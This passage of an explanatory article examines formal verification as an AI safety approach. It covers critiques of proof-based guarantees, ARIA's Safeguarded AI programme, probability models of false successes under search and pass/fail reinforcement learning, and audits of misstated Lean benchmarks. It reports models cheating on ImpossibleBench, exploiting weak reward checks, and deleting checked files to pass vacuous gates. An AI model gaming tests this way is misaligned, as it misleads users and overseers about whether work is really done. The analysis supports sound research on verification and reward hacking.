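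Words such as "harm" are much harder to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but verification would then require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

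In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that these problems rule out strong guarantees against most serious AI threats in the near term. He compares the proposals with the software for the Perseverance Mars lander, which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked with a formal tool. The tool ruled out certain bugs but could not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk.

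DNA screening would require a model of how a new virus affects the human body. Dickson thinks an accurate prediction would need a full physical simulation of the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data to start such a simulation are also missing, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is hard even to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

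Dickson also asks how buyers would know that a proof describes the DNA synthesizer they bought and not a machine with different wiring. They might have to take theirs apart to find out, and they would have no way to check a chatbot on a remote server.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one in the paper, because Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking orders against a fixed list doesn't require simulating a body. But the paper's longer example covers any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, which is the version Dickson criticizes. The narrow version is feasible because it leaves out viruses nobody has listed, including new ones an AI system might design.

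Other critics are less sweeping. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a mixture of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

### Short, public and reusable specifications

Supporters reply that the remaining risk is better placed in a specification than in an opaque AI system, because a specification can be much shorter than the output. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. They are writing about world models, but the argument also applies to specifications. The abstract specification of seL4, for example, is shorter than its C code. A short specification takes less time to review but can still be wrong. King's specification for prime numbers had only two clauses, and both were faulty.

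A specification can also be public. Regulators and outside experts could challenge its assumptions, as they do in other safety-critical industries, and rival countries could check each other's systems even if they don't trust each other much. Public review finds errors, but it can be slow. Needham and Schroeder's protocol was in print for 17 years before Lowe published his attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers could save work by verifying each new AI system against existing specifications. Correcting a shared specification would benefit everyone who uses it, but a mistake in it would affect every system verified against it. Later systems would probably be better at finding outputs that exploit the mistake.

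AI may also help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two versions differ. Dickson accepts that AI is improving at proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification.

### Mathematics and the physical world

These replies are most convincing for a closed domain such as mathematics, where the formal statement is the whole task. A proof of a faithful statement gives mathematicians what they asked for, and its value doesn't depend on events in the outside world. The main remaining danger is misformalization, which is common in collections of formal theorems.

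A proof about a program usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the hardware's physical properties. Attackers have broken into some verified systems this way.

A proof about physical harm is reliable only if both the specification and the world model are correct. Even if biologists agreed on a perfect definition of a harmful DNA sequence, the verifier could approve a dangerous one if the model of how viruses infect cells were wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, that is about 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

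Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objected that a proof about the real world might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid leaving those conditions. That reply seems adequate for physics, but biology is the bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physical laws alone don't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

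They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the model must also be readable enough for a human to audit, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest requiring the specification to hold across a whole range of possible human behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version for verification, with a measurable error between the two. For now this is mainly a research agenda.

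### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a £59m programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

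Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out a narrower plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has also moved £18m from training specialized AI models to building verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected mainstream models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

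ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems, such as energy grids, and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is less useful if people can get the same capabilities without it. ARIA doesn't list the specification objection among its reasons, but the change moves the programme closer to a closed domain.

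ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), argues that AI can speed up verification without having to be trusted, because a small kernel checks the proofs. It also concedes that a specification may be incomplete and the list of threats may omit real attacks. Each project will therefore run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week attacking it, and the last week is for review. The attackers provide some of the independence that De Millo and colleagues wanted, though a week without a successful attack is weak evidence that the specification and the list of threats are complete.

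The call offered £20m, and ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22m. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The first cycle was due to start on September 1, 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI produces more of the proofs. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple was more optimistic in ARIA's 2025 interview, saying that an AI system would find a trusted kernel much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is an advantage when the specification is right, but the empty-list program meets its faulty specification in every case, so a proof gives no more protection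 against that mistake than a test would.

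## Why more search can turn a flawed specification into a false success

Dalrymple and colleagues' concern about Goodhart's law doesn't always apply to outputs that a checker accepts or rejects. A simple probability model shows when extra search makes a faulty specification more dangerous and when it adds no harm. The model's numbers are illustrative unless a named study measured them.

### Sampling until something passes

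Suppose an AI system writes candidate programs for one specification, each independently of the others. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate passes and is an intended solution, and *q* the probability that it passes and is an unintended one. (This *q* is unrelated to the fraction *q* in the quantilizer bound.) With the faulty sorting specification, *p* covers programs that sort, and *q* covers programs that pass without sorting, such as the empty-list program.

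If the system stops at the first pass, an unintended solution may turn up on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

*q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)²*q* + … = *q*/(*p* + *q*).

With a limit of *n* attempts, the chance of getting any pass is

1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ,

but a pass is still unintended with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*), whatever the limit. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the same result in terms of the checker's *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Sampling until a pass is exactly as accurate as the checker is precise, and it takes 1/(*p* + *q*) attempts on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for a system that draws *n* candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. A larger budget therefore multiplies the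 chances of a true and a false success by the same factor.

The table compares an ordinary task with one that has no intended solution within the system's reach:

| Attempts | Intended result (*p* = 9%, *q* = 1%) | Unintended result (*p* = 9%, *q* = 1%) | Unintended result (*p* = 0, *q* = one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 59% | 7% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 10% | 63% |

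At every budget, one pass in ten is unintended on the ordinary task, whereas every pass is unintended on the impossible one. Ten attempts at the impossible task will almost surely produce no pass, so the user correctly concludes that the system failed. A million attempts will probably produce a pass, and the user will take it for a solution. Limiting the search, as a quantilizer does, would keep such false successes rare. A complete synthesis algorithm, like the one that let a robot block the corridor, is at the other extreme because it returns a passing strategy whenever one exists.

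*ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates the case *p* = 0 by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Any pass must therefore be a cheat. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. This suggests that a stronger model can have a higher *q* on such tasks, separate from any effect of making more attempts.

### Training on a pass/fail reward

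Sampling leaves the model as it was. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and for code or proofs the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many training methods add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, training tries to maximize

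(average reward under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π gives an output *y* with reward *R*(*y*) the probability

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. All passing outputs have the same reward, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio *q*:*p* therefore stays exactly where it was in the starting model. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), this is true for every value of β.

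The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for reading it this way. The starting model supplies the prior odds, and the reward is the evidence. If we learn only that two programs both pass, we have no reason to change the odds between them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for GRPO, a popular training method that scores each output against others for the same task. In an idealized version of GRPO, every update multiplies the probabilities of all passing outputs by the same factor, and the pass rate settles above the starting model's.

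Unintended solutions can become much more common even when their share of passing outputs stays the same. Suppose *p* is 0.9%, *q* is 0.1%, and β is 0.1. Each passing output then becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely relative to each failing one, and the pass rate rises from 1% to 99.6%. One passing output in ten is still unintended, so users receive an unintended solution on about 10% of requests, up from 0.1%.

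If *p* is 0 and *q* is one in a million, the ideal trained model produces the unintended solution 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Weakening the penalty has much the same effect as allowing more attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the ideal trained model's output distribution approaches that of sampling until an output passes. Mroueh cites a consistent earlier finding that models trained to satisfy checkable constraints began to exploit the reward when the KL penalty was weak.

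The result describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach. Training can only reinforce outputs the model produces, so it might never reinforce one that occurs once in a million attempts. Real training also tends to concentrate on a few of the passing outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. If one solution comes to dominate, it may be an unintended one, especially if the model already produced it often.

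A strong penalty can keep a model from concentrating on a few solutions, but the model may then solve fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several penalty strengths on a small language model. At the highest strength, the model kept nearly all the variety in its correct solutions to one kind of task and solved 83% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty reduced the share solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that replayed earlier solutions during training.

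Other researchers have changed the target of training to preserve variety, but under a faulty specification that variety can include errors. The method in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, by Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, removes incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. If the check is faulty, this preserves *q*:*p* too. GX-Chen and colleagues instead aim to make all high-reward outputs equally likely. The ratio would then depend on how many different unintended solutions exist, and a trick that the starting model hardly ever used could become as likely as its most common intended solution.

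### What changes the ratio

The ratio *q*:*p* rises most simply when the task gets harder. Sorting a list and returning an empty one are both easy, so a capable model will mostly sort. If the same faulty specification required a sorting method faster than any that exists, *p* would fall to zero, but the empty-list program would still pass. The user might not notice this difference between the tasks, particularly when nobody knows whether an intended solution exists.

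Costs for length or running time also change the ratio, because passing outputs no longer have equal rewards. If training deducts a little for each line of code, the ratio between two passing programs is multiplied by

exp(difference in reward/β).

Suppose the empty-list program receives 0.01 more reward than a real sorting program because it is shorter. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the ratio of empty-list programs to sorting programs grows by a factor of 22,000. If the starting model wrote 1,000 sorting programs for every empty-list program, the ideal trained model would write 22 empty-list programs for every sorting program.

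Some training methods apply such a shift repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one that regularly replaces the starting model used in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained model, because the accumulated penalty otherwise stalls progress. When rewards are equal, the ideal ratio stays the same after each replacement. But if a length penalty multiplies the ratio by 2.7 in one round, five rounds multiply it by almost 150.

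A preference for short programs has a similar effect without any training. Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 0.1%, and the unintended solutions are shorter than the intended ones. A system that submits a random passing candidate is wrong about 1% of the time. A system that submits the shortest passing candidate is wrong whenever it has found at least one unintended solution, which happens in 1% of cases with 10 candidates and 63% with 1,000. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of candidates grows, the highest-scoring one becomes only as reliable as the outputs at the very top of the scale, however reliable the average passing output is.

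Small trials may not reveal whether more search will produce false successes. On one school mathematics problem, Dorner and colleagues found that two verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy with few samples but diverged as the number of samples rose. They prove that, without more knowledge of the verifier's errors, results from a small budget can't rule out anything from total failure to perfect accuracy at a large one. This applies when a larger budget also means stricter selection by score. With pass/fail sampling on a single task, a larger budget doesn't change the accuracy of the outputs that pass.

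Penalizing longer programs can also help, because a program that lists memorized answers to the tests is often longer than one that computes them.

Finally, a model can learn a trick on one task and use it on another. The KL result assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each task separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all its tasks. Suppose that on some training tasks the only way to pass is to delete the files being checked, as with the vacuous gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues found. Training rewards deletion there, and the model may then try it on tasks it could have completed honestly. *q* rises on the tasks whose checks have the same fault. Useful skills also carry over and raise *p*, so the net effect depends on how many training tasks are easiest to pass with a trick.

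### Resampling code against incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) questioned many researchers' hope that weaker models could match stronger ones by trying more often. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. For each collection, they used the original, modest set of tests as the verifier and treated a later, much larger set as the truth. A program that passed the first set and failed the second was a false positive. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution also turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no fractions.

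Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task. Of the programs that passed, a larger share was wrong for weaker models than for stronger ones. For some weak models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No number of attempts could close that gap, because sampling until a program passes can't be more accurate than the passing programs are.

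They also asked when a user should stop trying. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they compared, even though they assigned no penalty to extra attempts. When errors were harmful enough, the best choice was not to try at all.

Later attempts can be riskier than early ones even though *q*/(*p* + *q*) is constant for each task in the model, because the ratio differs between tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. On the 58% of tasks that are easy, 87% of the generated programs are correct, compared with 13% on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 4% of passes on easy tasks are false, compared with 63% on hard tasks.

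Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. With these values, 16% of passes on the first attempt are false, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If the system keeps going until every task has a passing program, the share of tasks with correct results rises from 56% after the first attempt to 72%, but the share with false ones rises from 11% to 28%, so a pass becomes less trustworthy.

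The models in this study are now old, and people wrote the tests that served as the verifier, whereas many systems now rely on tests written by a language model. The effect also came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The limit follows from arithmetic, although better tests would raise it and stronger models reach it with fewer attempts.

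Iyengar later repeated part of the analysis with 17 models and found a pattern that looks like the reverse. The tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators: Iyengar's figures are shares of the *wrong* programs, whereas the limit on resampling depends on the share of the *passing* ones. Suppose a weak model is wrong 80% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its errors, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its errors:

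| | *p* | *q* | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Strong model | 90% | 3% | 3% |

The strong model's passes are more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes. But its remaining mistakes are harder for the tests to detect, perhaps because they are closer to correct solutions.

Repeating the check may not help. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using a majority vote of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine judgements added up to 4.8 points.

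Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer. This is correct if the checker is sound and the right answer means a valid proof of the formal statement. But whenever someone has misstated the theorem, the checker has false positives relative to what the mathematician meant.

### False successes across many statements

Theorems usually fall at one of the two extremes of the model. If the formal statement is faithful, every valid proof is an intended solution and *q* is zero. If the statement is too weak or about something else, nearly every valid proof fails to establish the theorem the mathematician wanted, and *p* is close to zero. Whether a success is false then depends mostly on which statement the prover solved.

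Suppose a collection contains 2,000 formal statements, of which 5%, or 100, are misstated. A misstatement often makes a hard theorem easy, for instance by leaving out the condition that made it difficult. The table shows three imaginary provers:

| Prover | Misstated theorems solved | Faithful theorems solved | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,900 (1%) | 34% |
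| Medium | 50 of 100 (50%) | 19 of 1,900 (1%) | 72% |
| Strong | 90 of 100 (90%) | 570 of 1,900 (30%) | 14% |

Most of the medium prover's successes are false, even though 95% of the statements are faithful, because it can exploit many of the mistakes but can prove only a few of the real theorems. The strong prover has a much lower share of false successes.

In general, if *m* is the misstated share of the collection, and a prover solves a share *a* of the misstated theorems and *b* of the faithful ones, the false share of its successes is

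*ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*).

A stronger prover has a lower false share if the added strength increases *b* by a larger factor than *a*. From the weak prover to the medium one, only *a* grows, so the false share rises. From the medium prover to the strong one, *a* less than doubles while *b* grows thirtyfold, so it falls. If every statement were provable, a prover that solved them all would have a false share of 5%, the same as the share of flawed statements in the collection.

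The number of false successes still rises from 50 to 90 between the medium and strong provers. The share matters to a mathematician examining one announced proof, but the number matters to someone who adds all the proved statements to a library without reading them, since later proofs may rely on any of them.

Repairs also change the figures. Suppose people had examined all the medium prover's successes and removed the 50 misstated theorems. Assuming the strong prover can solve everything the medium one solved, it would then add 40 false successes and 551 true ones, so only 7% of the new successes would be false.

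The share of false successes is highest for collections of famous unsolved problems, such as the open Erdős problems that AI provers have attempted since 2025. If the strong prover could solve only one in 1,000 faithful statements but 90% of the misstated ones, it would produce about 90 false successes and two true ones.

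## How often benchmark theorems are misstated, 2021–2026

In the example of the three imaginary provers, 5% of the formal statements were misstated. Most of the evidence about the real share comes from *benchmarks*, fixed collections of formal statements on which researchers compare provers. Several groups audited the best-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. When people read the statements closely, they often found a third or more wrong in some way, though their standards differed.

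### Why researchers trusted the statements

miniF2F, which dates from 2021, contains 488 problems from textbooks and school competitions, some of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). ProofNet (2023) has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. PutnamBench (2024) draws on the Putnam Competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates, from 1962 to 2023. FormalMATH (2025) is much larger, with 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level. Each entry pairs an English problem with a Lean statement that ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The prover has to replace the placeholder with a proof.

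Scores on these benchmarks seemed more reliable than scores that depend on a grader's opinion because the kernel checks every proof, but the statements received less scrutiny. Lean rejects a statement whose parts don't fit together, such as one that takes the square root of a triangle, but many wrong statements still compile. If a translator mistypes a variable's name, Lean may, under its default settings, add a new variable instead of reporting an error.

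*Ground False* (2026) points out that benchmarks for provers come without proofs that their statements are true. For benchmarks that test translation, only the people who made them have judged whether the Lean matches the English. *FormalMATH*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, nevertheless describes the benchmark's statements as "formally verified", which sounds like a guarantee of correctness.

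### Missing and contradictory conditions

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of miniF2F by hand. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, scanned five benchmarks with automatic tools and collected further errors by hand. They sort the faults as follows, according to the repair each one needs:

| Group | What goes wrong | Repair |
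|---|---|---|
| Specification | A condition or part of the question is missing, or there is one too many | Add or remove it |
| Formalization | The Lean misrepresents the problem, for example with contradictory hypotheses | Correct the translation |
| Domain and definition | The Lean uses the wrong kind of number or the wrong Mathlib concept | Choose the right one |
| Lean encoding | Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic | Rule out the cases where they differ |
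| Evaluation | The scoring accepts something that is not a full proof | Tighten the scoring |
| Maintenance | The English problem is wrong, or Lean and Mathlib have changed | Fix the source and record the versions |

One ProofNet exercise concerns a group (a set with an operation that obeys certain rules) of 312 elements. The student must show that it has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup, a special kind of subgroup, for some prime *p* that divides 312. In Lean the exercise became

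```lean
theorem exercise_4_5_14 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
  (hG : card G = 312) : ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The last line requires only that *p* be a natural number, so the prover can choose 1. The subgroup containing only the identity then qualifies, as it would in any finite group, and the proof doesn't use the number 312.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that an omission like this usually makes a theorem easier. That is true when the missing condition restricts what the prover has to find. If the missing condition is a hypothesis, the theorem is stronger than intended and may be false. One problem in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, is to prove that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint,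 so the statement was false.

A formal statement can also omit a hypothesis and still be true. Another ProofNet exercise, about linear maps, assumes that a vector space is finite-dimensional, but the Lean version does not. The result holds without this assumption, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it depends on it. Given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib accepts, every subspace has a complement, whatever the dimension of the space. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise, so anyone who proves it has also solved the exercise.

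Contradictory hypotheses lead to a vacuous pass. One CombiBench problem concerns a repeating sequence *W* whose shortest period is *N*. To say that no smaller number is a period, the translator wrote

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis covers *N*′ = 0, so it implies that 0 is not a period of the sequence. But shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence. A prover can therefore derive a contradiction from the hypothesis in a few lines without using the rest of the problem. CombiBench has since corrected the statement by requiring *N*′ to be greater than zero.

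### Simplified goals and answers given away

Ospanov and colleagues found more simplified statements than false ones in miniF2F. In one school problem, the infinite expression √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9, and the student has to show that *x* is 72. The Lean version requires only a proof of the intermediate step 9 = √(x + 9). The Lean version of a 1983 IMO problem includes the inequality but leaves out the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal.

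Other statements give the answer away. A multiple-choice question asks for the largest value of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC* when the three numbers are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The Lean goal is

```lean
a * m * c + a * m + m * c + a * c ≤ 112
```

The prover no longer has to find 112 or do the half of the proof that shows the expression can equal 112.

Hiding the answer from the prover can let it give a trivial one. A 1997 IMO problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = yˣ. The original miniF2F version lists the three solutions. Ospanov and colleagues replaced the list with a placeholder for a set, which the prover must fill in and then prove contains exactly the pairs that satisfy the equation. A prover could fill in "the set of pairs that satisfy the equation", which would make the claim true by definition, so someone still has to decide whether the prover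 has given a real answer.

Some problems are wrong before anyone translates them into Lean. In a discussion among Lean users, Voss (2025) examined an entry from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. According to the English statement, for any real number α there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers *p*, *q* such that *p*/*q* differs from α by less than 1/*q*². This fails for α = −2, because every positive fraction is more than 2 away from it and 1/*q*² is never more than 1. The Lean version adds another fault by not requiring the pairs to be different, so one pair could serve every time.

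### Lean's arithmetic

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but Lean sets it to 0. The square root of a negative real number is also 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. These conventions save a lot of work in proofs and cause no trouble as long as the translator remembers them.

A FormalMATH problem compares the set *M* of numbers of the form *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. *M* consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. *N* consists of the same numbers and 1, so *M* is a proper subset of *N*. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which changes *N*:

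| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Now *N* lacks 2, so the statement is false. In fact, *N* has become a proper subset of *M*.

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down. A problem that asks for the smallest integer *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9 has the answer 5, but in Lean 1/2 is 0 and *n*/9 stays 0 until *n* reaches 9, so the formal statement, which gives 5 as the answer, is false.

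Mathlib's definitions can also be unexpected. Its power function for real numbers makes the cube root of −8 equal to 1, because it takes the real part of a complex root. One miniF2F problem has the hypothesis ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* = 3 and the goal *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. Under Mathlib's definition, some negative values of *r* satisfy the hypothesis but not the goal. Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal counterexample.

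Division by zero caused a subtler difficulty in a problem from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. miniF2F included three hypotheses that the denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted them as help that the contestants never received. The Lean theorem then also covers values of *x* that make a denominator zero, with that fraction counted as 0. If the first denominator is zero, for instance, the other two are −16 and −40, and the left side is −1/16 + 1/20, which is not 0. The other two cases fail as well, so the theorem is still true. But the prover now has to deal with three cases that a contestant would dismiss at once, and with other numbers one of them might have produced a false solution.

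### What the audits counted

Ospanov and colleagues read every miniF2F problem in English and in Lean, rewrote more than 300 of the Lean statements, and supplied proofs. They classed 88 problems as "simplified" and 81 as "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed significantly. Another 16 statements were unprovable, which brings the total to 185 of 488, or 38%. This fits their estimate that about 40% of the Lean statements contained an error. When they count every mismatch between the English and the Lean, the share is more than half.

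*Ground False* examines 367 ProofNet statements using Lean checks of whether a statement can be proved, a language model's judgement of faithfulness, and human review. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful in some other way. The same procedure gave error rates from 4.8% to 60.0% on six other benchmarks. *Ground False* attributes most of this variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark.

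Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing 10,318 entries. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, most of them about possible arithmetic errors, and certified 398 of the warnings as definite faults, such as a theorem with a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. These totals are not error rates, because an entry can trigger several warnings and the 13 versions include many copies of the same problems.

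More than half of the certified faults, 208, are in ProverBench, and 199 of those involve an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An axiom in a problem file lets a prover cite something it should have proved. The tool labels these faults "unsound axiom", which is too strong for the paper's example, an axiom stating that if *a* > −1, then −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1. That is true and easy to prove, so the axiom saves the prover work but can't lead to a contradiction.

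Because the audits used such different methods, the results for a single benchmark can differ enormously:

| Benchmark | Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Unprovable statements | 3% |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Errors in the Lean | about 40% |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Any mismatch with the English | more than 50% |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | False statements | 28% |
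| ProofNet | *Ground False* | False or otherwise unfaithful statements | 56% |
| ProofNet | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Faults certified automatically | at most 1.3% |
| FormalMATH | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Faults certified automatically | at most 2.5% |

The low figures in the last two rows mostly reflect the limits of automatic checking. Similar tools in *ProofPatch* (2026) were rarely wrong when they reported a definite fault, but they detected only 5 to 8% of unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but did not express the intended theorem.

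The high figures include many differences that hardly matter to someone who wants to rely on a proof. Ospanov and colleagues count it as a simplification when miniF2F writes the logarithm of 2 to base 40 as log 2 / log 40. The two are equal, so a proof of either version establishes the same result, although all three provers they tried failed on the version with the original notation. In the linear-map exercise, the Lean statement is stronger than the English one, so a proof of it would also suffice. The more important figure is the share of statements whose proofs would not establish the intended theorem, which none of these audits reports directly.

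Auditors can also disagree about which version is right. The automatic tools warn about any division whose denominator might be zero, so they would flag the corrected version of the 1990 problem but not the original. They gave 45 such warnings for each corrected version of miniF2F, compared with 34 for a widely used Lean 4 port of the original. They also certified eight faults in each corrected version, including three counterexamples, although Ospanov and colleagues say they proved every statement. The two claims can't both be true of the same files, so the released files may have changed. The paper also contains at least one slip. For a multiple-choice question whose options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, the corrected Lean lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The statement is still provable because the answer is 2.

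Benchmarks also exist in many versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several for miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one they used. In one port, certified faults fell from 13 in November 2023 to 6 in the current version, so an error rate may describe files that nobody uses any more.

These problems also occur outside Lean. Brunello and colleagues (2026) inspected two collections, FOLIO and MALLS, that pair English sentences with formulas of first-order logic, a simpler formal language. About 39% of the formulas were wrong in the part of FOLIO they examined, and 36% in their sample of MALLS. They also judged 16% of the English sentences from FOLIO and 48% of those from MALLS ambiguous, and an ambiguous sentence may have no single faithful translation.

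### Effects on scores

False statements lower a prover's score because nobody can prove them. The ProofNet set has 104 false statements among its 367, so a perfect prover could solve at most 72% of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable problems from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, whereas neither had solved any before the correction.

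Weak statements raise the score. Both effects appear in Ospanov and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems of miniF2F:

| Problems in the original | Number | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

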